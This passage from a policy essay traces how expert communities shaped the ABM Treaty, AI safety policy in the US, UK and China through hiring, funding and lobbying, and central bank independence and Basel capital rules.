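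The community had persuaded the defence secretary, but the decision still went against it. It had helped to keep the system small, however, and Johnson thought that a thin system might help in negotiations. The experts' theory survived as the American position in talks with Moscow, and this is the most important selection in Adler's account.

### Carrying the argument to Moscow

American scientists had begun trying to persuade their Soviet colleagues several years earlier, through the Pugwash Conferences. When these meetings began in 1957, the two countries' scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy with each other. The Soviet government chose its delegates, watched them, and hoped to use the meetings for propaganda. In January 1964, at a conference in India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defence.

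Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* reports that the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical that month but had become more sympathetic by the end of the year, after informal meetings with Americans. Soviet readers could have found the argument in American journals, but those journals discussed it in terms of American interests. In person, people the Soviets had come to trust could explain why a missile shield might be bad for the Soviet Union. By 1967 one leading Soviet scientist was defending limits at a conference while a military official from the same delegation opposed them, and political leaders noticed the dispute.

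Rani relies mainly on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who used Russian archives and interviews for *Unarmed Forces*. Evangelista concludes that transnational groups sometimes played a crucial part in moderating Soviet policy by bringing information and ideas into a closed society.

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was harder to convince. Over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara urged him to accept limits on nuclear arms. Kosygin had already told Johnson that offensive weapons caused far more tension than missile defences, and he insisted on discussing both together, according to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. He also said he was shocked that McNamara had compared the two by price.

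Kosygin may have suspected a trick rather than misunderstood the theory. A few months earlier he had told the British that he "fully understood the technicalities" and the cost, according to a record in the National Security Archive. In August a letter from Moscow to the American secretary of state, also in the archive, denied that Washington was trying to "freeze an advantage". The Soviets had reason to suspect this, since the United States was well ahead in long-range missiles. By the time formal talks opened in November 1969, the Soviets had largely caught up in land-based missiles and were willing to propose extensive limits on defences themselves.

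### What the treaty said

The preamble to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, states the community's causal belief that limiting missile defences would do much to slow the build-up of offensive weapons and make nuclear war less likely. The treaty barred both countries from defending their whole territory. Each could keep one defensive site around its capital and another around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The treaty also banned systems based at sea, in the air or in space. In 1974 the two countries reduced the limit to one site each.

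A companion agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years but did not limit the number of warheads. The United States was then fitting several warheads to each missile, a programme that would raise the number on land-based Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to about 2,100, according to the *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper. Officials had justified multiple warheads partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences. The treaty removed most of that reason, but the programme continued.

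### Did the Soviets believe it?

The Soviet government defended the treaty in the Americans' own terms, both publicly and privately. Rani points out that this could have been diplomatic courtesy, since talking about stability was an easy way to show that Moscow was ready to make a deal.

Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. At Glassboro, Kosygin told Johnson that Soviet agencies were pressing him for more civilian spending, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. But saving money can't be the whole explanation, because he also told Johnson that talk of cutting military budgets was academic while the Vietnam War continued. Leonid Brezhnev and Kosygin later wanted an arms control success for its own sake. Soviet missile defences had also gone badly, so the Soviets might have given up little by accepting a ban that stopped the Americans from building something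 better.

Rani thinks two possibilities are about equally likely. Either Soviet leaders had already given up on the technology and would have signed the treaty without the theory, or they still had hopes for it and the scientists' warnings were crucial. There is little direct evidence either way. Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's notes on a 1994 interview. Rani was also writing for philanthropists who might fund unofficial diplomacy, and deliberately picked its most famous success. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often such meetings work, which matters when people cite Pugwash as a model for dialogues between Western and Chinese AI scientists.

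Soviet behaviour in the 1980s fits the theory better. After President Reagan proposed a space-based shield in 1983, studies led by the physicist Roald Sagdeev advised Moscow to rely on cheaper countermeasures instead of copying it, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. Nazarkin (2021) reports that Soviet negotiators offered to cut offensive weapons if both sides promised to stay in the treaty for 15 to 20 years. They were now linking defence to offence, as McNamara had urged Kosygin to do. But a country afraid of superior American technology would have made the same offer without believing that shields are dangerous in general.

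The scientists probably gave Soviet leaders a respectable argument for an agreement they already had several reasons to want. The evidence for Adler's account is stronger on the American side, where documents show the same few people making the same argument from academic seminars to the Cabinet.

### What the experts left out

Haas says that several expert communities, including this one, framed their issues early and brought about their preferred outcomes "to the exclusion of others". In this case, the main outcome excluded was disarmament. The two countries still promised "general and complete disarmament" in the treaty's preamble, but the theory behind the treaty required each to keep enough weapons to destroy the other. The biochemist Paul Doty, a Pugwash veteran, called mutual deterrence an "unpleasant code by which to live" that had nevertheless worked, as quoted in the National Security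 Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021).

Disarmament had made little progress before the arms controllers arrived, so they may have replaced a hopeless project with a useful one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) credits the treaty with increasing stability and making later cuts in both arsenals possible. Rani more cautiously argues that the treaty improved relations and made later talks easier, but that neither side was about to build a full shield in 1972, and that the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly afterwards. That growth counts against the belief stated in the treaty's preamble. Arms controllers could answer that the race would have been worse without the treaty, which nobody can disprove.

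The same people had also worked for the military establishment whose weapons they analysed, but they still opposed the Joint Chiefs on missile defence at the January 1967 meeting. Wiesner, who had spent much of his career on defensive systems, told Johnson he was now convinced that "defense doesn't work". This is close to how Haas hopes experts will respond to evidence against their beliefs.

Their background probably affected what they left out more than what they proposed. Nobody at the meeting suggested cutting the American offensive arsenal, and the most anyone mentioned was a freeze. York opposed deploying missile defences but wanted to continue "vigorous" research on them. The advice threatened one expensive new system but not the laboratories or the existing missile forces. Whether that counts as capture depends on whether deeper cuts were possible in 1967, and Soviet behaviour gives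 little reason to think they were.

### The rivals return

Some of the treaty's most effective opponents came from the community of experts that had produced it. Wohlstetter, whose work on surprise attack had helped start arms control, supported missile defence in 1969 and later disputed that the superpowers were in an arms race. Donald Brennan, who edited one of the field's founding books, mocked mutual assured destruction with the acronym MAD. Paul Nitze helped negotiate the 1972 agreements, and in 1976 he helped found the Committee on the Present Danger to warn that the Soviets were pulling ahead.

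That same year the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess the agency's intelligence on Soviet forces. The panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes and including Nitze, concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority and thought they could win a nuclear war. Some of its reasoning was poor. For example, when it found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one secretly. But it fairly criticized arms controllers for assuming too readily that Soviet generals thought as they did. In the early 1960s those generals had still planned to strike first in a crisis.

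Reagan belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger and gave government posts to more than 30 of its other members. His administration then tried to reinterpret the treaty to permit tests of space-based defences. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, it also proposed more radical disarmament than the arms controllers had. By Nazarkin's account, the Americans offered to stay in the treaty for ten years if both sides eliminated all ballistic missiles within that time. The Soviets refused because they had no air bases near the United States and depended on missiles much more than the Americans did.

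The treaty outlasted Reagan's presidency and the Soviet Union, though support for it weakened on both sides. In June 1992 Boris Yeltsin and President George H. W. Bush agreed to develop a joint missile defence, and Savelyev's *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* (1992) called the treaty a formidable obstacle to that plan. Burr's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001) reported that by November 2001 President George W. Bush was determined to change the treaty fundamentally. A month later he gave the required six months' notice, and the United States withdrew in June 2002.

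The treaty had created a permanent commission to settle disputes and a review every five years, the kind of institution that Haas expects to preserve experts' ideas. These arrangements helped the two governments manage the treaty while both wanted one, but they could not stop Bush, whose advisers held a different theory, from withdrawing. His advisers also worried about small attacks from countries such as North Korea, much as Johnson had worried about China, and the theory of two evenly matched rivals applied less well to such attacks.

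Both sides of the debate could cite later events. In May 2002, with the withdrawal already under way, the United States and Russia agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads by well over half, so the end of the treaty did not bring the quick build-up that the theory implied. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons and presented them as Russia's answer to American missile defences.

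## How people, money and advice carry AI beliefs into government

In the 1960s the Pentagon adopted arms control ideas partly by hiring people who held them, several from RAND. RAND's staff played a similar part in AI policy in 2023, when, according to Politico, they helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting rules for the most powerful models. Politico also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of work on catastrophic risks from AI. Critics saw a wealthy donor steering policy through a respected research institute. One reply is that the White House needed people who understood AI and RAND employed some of them.

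### Fellows and their funders

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mostly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. In 2017 it gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start a centre at Georgetown University that advises officials on AI and security. The centre's first director, Jason Matheny, later worked in Biden's White House and then became head of RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had also funded.

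Fellowships put people inside the offices that write laws. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy also funds, recruits people with technical knowledge and supports them while they work in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks. Politico counted more than a dozen of its AI fellows in October 2023. Companies pay for congressional staff too. In their study of regulatory capture, Wei and colleagues cite another 2023 Politico report about key staff in the AI debate who were funded by companies such as Google and Microsoft. One academic they interviewed said some government jobs exist only if an outsider pays for them.

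A fellow may brief a legislator, suggest questions for a hearing or comment on a bill, which can matter a great deal in an office where nobody else knows the subject. But the legislator still decides, and nobody seems to have compared similar offices with and without a fellow. There is little testimony on whether technical staff push for stricter laws, but a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that having more technical staff sometimes makes an office less likely to choose the most extreme kinds of regulation.

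### Moves between labs and government

Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, hired directly from the labs. Jade Leung, an OpenAI co-author of the frontier AI paper, joined in autumn 2023 and became its chief technology officer. In 2025 Leung also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) puts the institute's annual budget at £50 million and its full-time staff at more than 100.

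The American institute began in a similar way, making Paul Christiano its head of AI safety in April 2024. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and then founded the nonprofit that METR, which tests AI models, grew out of. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from Biden's White House, resigned soon after President Trump took office in 2025, and joined Anthropic. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept many of its core functions.

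These recruits knew how to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, which very few people outside the labs knew how to do. They also brought opinions about which dangers were worth testing for.

Officials have also left government to work with AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025 and said the pay would go to charity. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired former Army secretary Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. Former officials bring companies contacts and knowledge of how decisions get made, but they don't necessarily share the labs' fears. Cédric O, a former French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements.

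Wei and colleagues found that experts disagreed about how much this traffic mattered. Some did not consider it a major problem in early 2024. Others expected it to grow once there were rules, because the people who wrote the rules would be valuable to the companies that had to follow them.

### Advice in public and in private

On 24 May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met Sunak at Downing Street. The statement that followed listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed, and the Guardian reported this as the first time Downing Street had acknowledged such a risk. Less than six months later, Sunak hosted the Bletchley summit. The three executives may well have influenced his thinking, but the order of events does not prove it, because ChatGPT had already made AI front-page news and Sunak wanted a leading role for Britain in the technology.

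Private access of this kind goes mostly to companies. According to figures that Wei and colleagues collected, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry. In Washington, industry employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI that year. Most of these people were probably not warning officials about extinction. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public, so testimony such as Altman's is an unreliable guide to what companies tell officials privately.

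Public consultations are open to everyone, but companies have more staff to answer them. One policy analyst thought the volume of industry comments on an American framework for managing AI risk might have been an attempt to overwhelm the officials reading them. No other interviewee raised this.

Advisers influence policy most directly when they write the draft that officials start from. Yoshua Bengio's working group on the European code of practice and the three scholars who advised California's governor both did this. Most of these advisers came from universities and research institutes. Companies commented on the drafts but did not write them.

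### What 17 interviews found

Kevin Wei and colleagues asked people close to AI policy which of these channels companies were using. Wei conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The team recruited interviewees through lists of experts, relevant employers, web searches and personal referrals, and sought a range of backgrounds and ideologies. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people in American civil society, and four with people at European or British organisations. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

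Wei showed the interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which were most relevant to AI.

| Channel | Interviews naming it | What interviewees described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies hold workshops that steer officials towards some harms and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials privately, at panels and over dinner |
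| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university research and supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their training data and publicise flattering examples |
| Status | 7 | Officials adopt an executive's views because they admire the person |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets |
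| Donations and gifts | 4 | Investors promise money to candidates who oppose regulation |

Interviewees often described agenda-setting as a way to prevent regulation. They had heard companies argue that rules would lose America an arms race with China, that safety and innovation conflict, or that open-source software is too valuable to regulate. Most worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors. Companies therefore often used agenda-setting, the channel interviewees named most frequently, to send a message quite unlike Amodei's warnings. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many thought they had too much influence.

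The academic examples show how hard it is to find independent experts. One researcher described being with a group of people at an AI ethics conference who were all very critical of corporate influence. When the researcher asked how many had ever had ties to DeepMind, a large share of them had.

Wei and colleagues measured how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much the channel changed policy. An expert can see a company invite a senator's staff to dinner, but can rarely know how the senator would have voted without it. The team showed every expert the same table, which probably led some to name channels they would not have thought of themselves. Experts who read the same newspapers may also repeat the same stories. Only two of the interviews were with people who had worked in the congressional offices that companies lobby. Because the team set out to study harmful influence, it had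 little reason to record cases in which a company taught an official something useful and true. The team acknowledges that its sample was not random and that the findings may not apply outside the United States or to later years.

Even research on who influences AI policy draws on a small group of people who know one another, and this study is connected to that network. Wei and colleagues worked on it through a RAND centre, with money from RAND's donors. They thank Markus Anderljung, first author of the frontier AI paper, and Karson Elmgren, who later co-wrote the study of China's AI safety association, for comments or conversations. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and the researchers were critical of industry.

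### Lobbying money

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most (Bloomberg Government, *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*). In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, while Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times). In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

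Each company's total covers every subject it lobbies on, so much of Google's or Microsoft's may have nothing to do with AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists focused on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met members of both houses of Congress and officials from the White House and Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). At least some of this spending went toward promoting the beliefs in Amodei's essays, including those on chip exports. It is harder to know whether the lobbyists persuaded the officials they met.

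Lobbying money does little to explain how those beliefs first reached governments. In 2023, the year of the Downing Street meeting, the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order, Anthropic spent only $210,000 on lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Its lobbying grew many times over in the next two years, while the White House became less interested in AI safety. Any influence the company had in 2023 must have come mainly from its expertise and reputation, and from people outside it who agreed with its leaders.

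### Lab leaders on opposite sides of an election

In the 2026 midterm elections, people from rival labs funded opposing campaigns. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend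 the money on elections.

The two networks spent more on Alex Bores's Democratic primary for a seat in Congress than on any other race. Bores is a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and favoured safety rules.

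Neither network did well in November. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, but most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, whose opponent won after calling her "Data Center Darline". By October, Altman had said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by the end of October, and campaign finance experts told him the networks had realised how unpopular AI was.

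Political money can have an effect even when it fails to change an election result. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to write an AI bill, and nobody would record that decision. The money also goes beyond congressional races. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that super PACs on both sides spent on state elections. AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits by late September, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

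Both sides of the fight over AI regulation have money, though the companies and investors opposing regulation have more to spend. Public First's $15 million for Bores contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The campaigns are also evidence against the idea that lab leaders form a single epistemic community. Brockman and Amodei once worked together at OpenAI and both expect AI to become extremely powerful, yet they funded campaigns for opposite policies.

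### How the ideas reached Beijing

American super PACs and fellowships can't enter China's political system, but concern about catastrophic AI risk still reached the Chinese government, mostly through scientists. Singer and colleagues traced how this happened, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents.

A few Chinese scientists were already worried about AI in the late 2010s. In 2021 a committee advising the science ministry, led by the policy scholar Xue Lan, published ethical norms that called for AI always to remain under human control. In May 2023 several prominent Chinese experts joined Western colleagues in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October a smaller group, again with Western colleagues, signed a letter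 in Oxford calling for coordinated global action.

That letter came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. One of its main conveners is Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University whom President Xi Jinping has publicly praised. Yao has also given such warnings in China. At a 2024 conference in Shanghai, he compared AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

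Chinese officials attended the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. In June 2024, at a conference in Beijing, the American physicist Max Tegmark prompted several Chinese panellists to say they would like an institute too. The following month, the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then tried to become the national institute, and some put up websites claiming the role.

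In February 2025, the government responded by including most of them. Experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Tsinghua, state-backed research centres and other bodies, in Paris alongside that month's AI summit. It calls for early warnings about AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. As of mid-2025, it had no visible staff or budget of its own and did not test models. Its website was only in English, and it described its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*

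The experts changed the ideas as they passed them on. The association's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who became the association's public champion, disagreed with Bengio, arguing that open models can be safer because outsiders can find their faults. That argument suits China, where companies release many of their models openly.

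Singer and colleagues credit the association's founders with a real victory, but they doubt that the party supported it mainly out of fear of AI. They think party leaders wanted a seat in international discussions. There are some signs of an effect within China. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments modelled partly on international ones, and in April 2025 the party's Politburo held a study session whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks". But the official explanation of the party's 2024 goal mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, not loss of control. Later in 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* still described obstacles to the association gaining the influence it sought.

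Singer has a stake in how people see such contacts because he convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment. As with the Pugwash meetings of the Cold War, it is easier to show that scientists on both sides came to use the same arguments than that their governments acted on them. Still, the Chinese case shows that the ideas can spread without American donors paying officials' staff.

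### Did a funded network steer policy?

The strongest argument that donors steered policy is that they influenced which experts were available to governments, which they could do without instructing anyone. In 2023, governments suddenly wanted people who understood advanced AI, and many of those available had worked at a lab, held a grant from Open Philanthropy, or both. If foundations had spent the previous decade training experts on automation and employment, ministers would have found different people to hire and probably heard more about jobs.

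But the governments did the hiring, and they needed testers who did not work for the companies. People with the necessary skills would nearly always come from the industry or groups close to it. The former staffer in Wei and colleagues' study described a similar problem with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former officials who knew a lot about cybercrime. At a hearing, those former officials gave Congress helpful information mixed with points that suited the company.

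The change of government in 2025 offers a rough test of the network's influence in Washington, which evidently depended on having leaders who wanted its advice. Trump revoked Biden's executive order within hours of taking office in January, and in Paris the next month Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The fellowships, grants and think tanks were all still there, so if the network had been steering American policy, Trump should have found it hard to change course. The renamed institute did keep working, which fits Haas's account of how institutions preserve experts' ideas.

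Advocates' accounts also fit poorly with the idea that a network is in control. Whittlestone writes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that officials' interest in safety has risen and fallen dramatically, perhaps because of changes of government, competing priorities and a more competitive mood. Whittlestone also co-wrote the frontier AI paper, so this view comes from someone whose advice governments did take. In June 2025, an adviser quoted in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) said that most of Congress did not seem to believe companies' claims to be building superintelligence.

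Advocates have a reason to play down their success, since a group that says it is losing can ask donors for more money. Some also blame organisations on their own side, which they say discuss extinction freely in private but leave it out of their submissions to officials for fear of looking unserious and losing access. If so, some officials may never have heard the argument about extinction that they seem to have rejected.

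Leicht writes in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that world leaders have partly accepted that AI will be a big deal, but have not drawn the conclusions about safety that advocates hoped for and have instead competed harder for a share of the technology.

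## How central bankers' shared doctrine shaped monetary and banking rules

President Trump undid much of what AI safety advocates had won from Biden, but central bankers had found a way to protect their preferred policy from elections. They believed that inflation stays lower when politicians cannot give the central bank orders, and in the 1990s dozens of governments made their central banks independent by law. Central bankers and bank supervisors also drew up international rules on how much capital a bank needs. Shared expert beliefs explain much about the independence laws but less about the first capital rules, which owed more to American and British power.

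### The case for independence

Suppose everyone expects 2% inflation, and workers accept pay rises to match. A government facing an election then has the central bank cut interest rates. Spending picks up and inflation reaches 5%. Wages have fallen behind prices, so companies hire more people. The next year workers ask for 5%, and the extra jobs disappear while the inflation stays. After this happens a few times, people stop believing the government when it promises low inflation. If ministers cannot instruct the central bank's governor, the governor has less reason to break such a promise, so people are more likely to trust it.

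Economists developed this argument in the late 1970s and the 1980s, after years of high inflation. It combines a causal belief with the value judgment that stable prices matter enough to take a decision away from elected governments. It gives more power to central bankers, who were among its keenest supporters.

The best-known evidence is a comparison of 16 rich countries that Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published in 1993, the year after governments signed the treaty that created Europe's monetary union. Between 1955 and 1988, inflation averaged about 3% in West Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, where governments had far more control. Countries with independent banks did not grow more slowly. But a comparison of 16 countries can't rule out the economist Adam Posen's objection that some countries dislike inflation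 more, or have financial industries that do, and so both create independent central banks and keep prices stable.

Britain offers a cleaner test. In May 1997 a new government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates, and the long-term inflation rate implied by bond prices fell almost at once. Investors evidently believed that an independent central bank would keep inflation low, though that doesn't prove them right. In 2022 inflation passed 9% in the United States and 10% in the euro area, so independence doesn't guarantee low inflation. The doctrine has respectable support, but governments adopted it with more confidence than the evidence justified.

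### The Delors Committee

In 1970 a committee under Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister, proposed a European monetary union with a common system of central banks and a central body to steer economic policy. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, links that design to the Keynesian view, then dominant, that governments should manage the economy through spending and taxes. The consensus had shifted by 1989, when a committee under Jacques Delors published a new plan. The committee wanted an independent system of central banks with price stability as its goal, and had little faith in active management of budgets.

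Delors, the president of the European Commission, sat on the committee with the governors of the 12 national central banks, three outside experts and a second commissioner. *Achieving a Shared Consensus* (Vianelli, 2022) reconstructs their meetings from the archive of Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, an Italian central banker who helped draft the report. Because several governors were reluctant, Delors kept the discussion on how to build a monetary union and away from whether Europe should have one.

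The most important of these was Karl-Otto Pöhl, president of West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. Neighbouring governments had promised to keep their currencies close to the German mark, so in practice they had to follow the Bundesbank's interest rates. Pöhl considered staying away but concluded that the Bundesbank could influence the outcome only by taking part. After the first meeting, in September 1988, he circulated two papers setting out the German conditions, which included a central bank free of political control and common limits on government deficits and debts.

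French officials wanted a European central bank because it would give them a say over interest rates that the Germans then set alone. But they thought governments should have a decisive role in running monetary policy. Jacques de Larosière, governor of the Bank of France, was still defending that role in a paper he sent the committee in October. On 1 December he told President François Mitterrand that France would have to accept an independent bank if it wanted an agreement with the Germans. Mitterrand saw no alternative and gave his support. When Pöhl learned of this, he first understood that a deal was possible.

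The committee nearly failed anyway. In March 1989 Pöhl arrived with more than 30 pages of amendments and accused Delors and the drafters of writing "their report". The members still agreed unanimously that spring. *The role of the Delors Committee in the creation of EMU* (Verdun, 1997) reports that their blueprint went into the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 with few changes.

Verdun concludes that the Delors Committee fits Haas's definition of an epistemic community. The governors were recognised experts and, by the end at least, they all endorsed price stability and independence. The committee fits less well on the requirement of a common policy aim, since Pöhl and Robin Leigh-Pemberton of the Bank of England had serious doubts about the project they were designing. Politicians had also picked the members, so the members' agreement is weaker evidence of who persuaded whom.

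Mitterrand seems to have conceded central bank independence to get a deal, and nothing in Vianelli's account suggests that he had come to believe in it. Kaelberer (2003), in *Knowledge, power and monetary bargaining*, attributes the treaty's content largely to underlying structural factors and credits the central bankers mainly with easing the process. That seems about right for France, but it doesn't explain why the Germans set the conditions they did. The doctrine helps explain this, because the Bundesbank had the strongest position in Europe and its leaders believed in independence. If they had believed in close cooperation with finance ministers, Europe would probably have a different central bank.

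### Teaching the doctrine in post-communist countries

After communism, governments in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union had to rebuild their central banks almost from nothing. *Priests of Prosperity* (Johnson, 2016) draws on more than 160 interviews with central bankers, aid providers, policymakers and financiers in 17 countries over 15 years. Johnson argues that a powerful international community of central bankers turned these institutions from "command-economy cash cows" into Western-style guardians of stable money. Western central banks sent advisers and trained the new central bankers, who joined their professional network.

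This is better evidence of persuasion than Mitterrand's concession, because the new central bankers learned the doctrine as part of learning the job. Their parliaments may have had other motives, since the Maastricht Treaty required any country that hoped to join the European Union to make its central bank independent. A legislator could therefore vote for independence without having heard the argument about inflation. Interviews with central bankers are good evidence of what the bankers came to think, but not of why politicians went along.

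The European Central Bank's doctrine has changed since then. Quaglia and Verdun (2025), in *The European Central Bank*, describe a shift in focus from price stability to several kinds of stability, as crises struck and new people took over senior posts. Haas would expect experts to revise beliefs that events had undermined, but because the officials changed too, it is hard to tell how many of them changed their minds.

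### Why the first banking rules are a different case

A bank's capital is money that its shareholders stand to lose. If a bank lends 100, using 8 from shareholders and 92 from depositors, it can lose 8 before the depositors are in danger. Shareholders often prefer to put in less, since they keep the profits in good years and governments tend to rescue depositors in bad ones. Regulators therefore require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital.

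In the early 1980s, several governments could not repay their debts to large international banks. Kapstein (1992) reports in *Between Power and Purpose* that central bankers agreed that a run on one such bank could lead to a global catastrophe, but did not at first agree on what to do about it. They shared a causal belief but not a policy aim, and Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires both. Kapstein writes that the article "does not argue that the central bankers were an epistemic community". Haas, who counts five epistemic communities and two "epistemic-like" ones in the special issue, also sets Kapstein's regulators apart from the clear cases.

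Kapstein attributes the eventual agreement to the power of the United States and Britain and to their governments' shared goal. In January 1987 the two countries announced a joint capital standard. Other governments had good reason to negotiate because their banks needed to do business in New York and London. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors from the main financial centres, published a proposal that December and adopted the first Basel accord in 1988. Experts had to work out what counted as capital and how to measure it, but they got agreement because the two governments controlled the New York and London markets.

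### How banks came to measure their own risk

The Basel rules start from a simple formula:

required capital = 8% × amount lent × risk weight

Under the 1988 accord, regulators set fixed risk weights for broad groups of assets. An ordinary loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed 8 of capital for a loan of 100, whether the borrower was a solid manufacturer or close to bankruptcy. Critics soon pointed out that this encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies, because those companies paid more interest and the bank needed no extra capital.

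The second accord, Basel II, was meant to fix this by matching capital to risk. Germany introduced it in 2007. A bank could keep fixed weights or, if supervisors approved, use its own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A formula then converted the estimate into a risk weight. If the weight was 40%, a loan of 100 needed 3.2 of capital, so 8 of capital could support loans of 250.

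That is sensible if the estimate is right. But if the bank loses 5% of what it lent, a bank with 8 of capital per 100 lent has 3 left, while a bank with 3.2 has lost 1.8 more than its capital. Supervisors therefore approved a model only after a bank had used it internally for at least three years, and required the bank to check it every year afterwards. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of settings, and knew them far better than the supervisors did. The same problem arises when AI companies write their own safety thresholds.

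### What German loan records revealed

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares the banks' estimates with what happened to the loans, using the Bundesbank's register of all lending relationships worth at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 had applied to use their own models. These were mostly the largest banks and accounted for about half of the loans.

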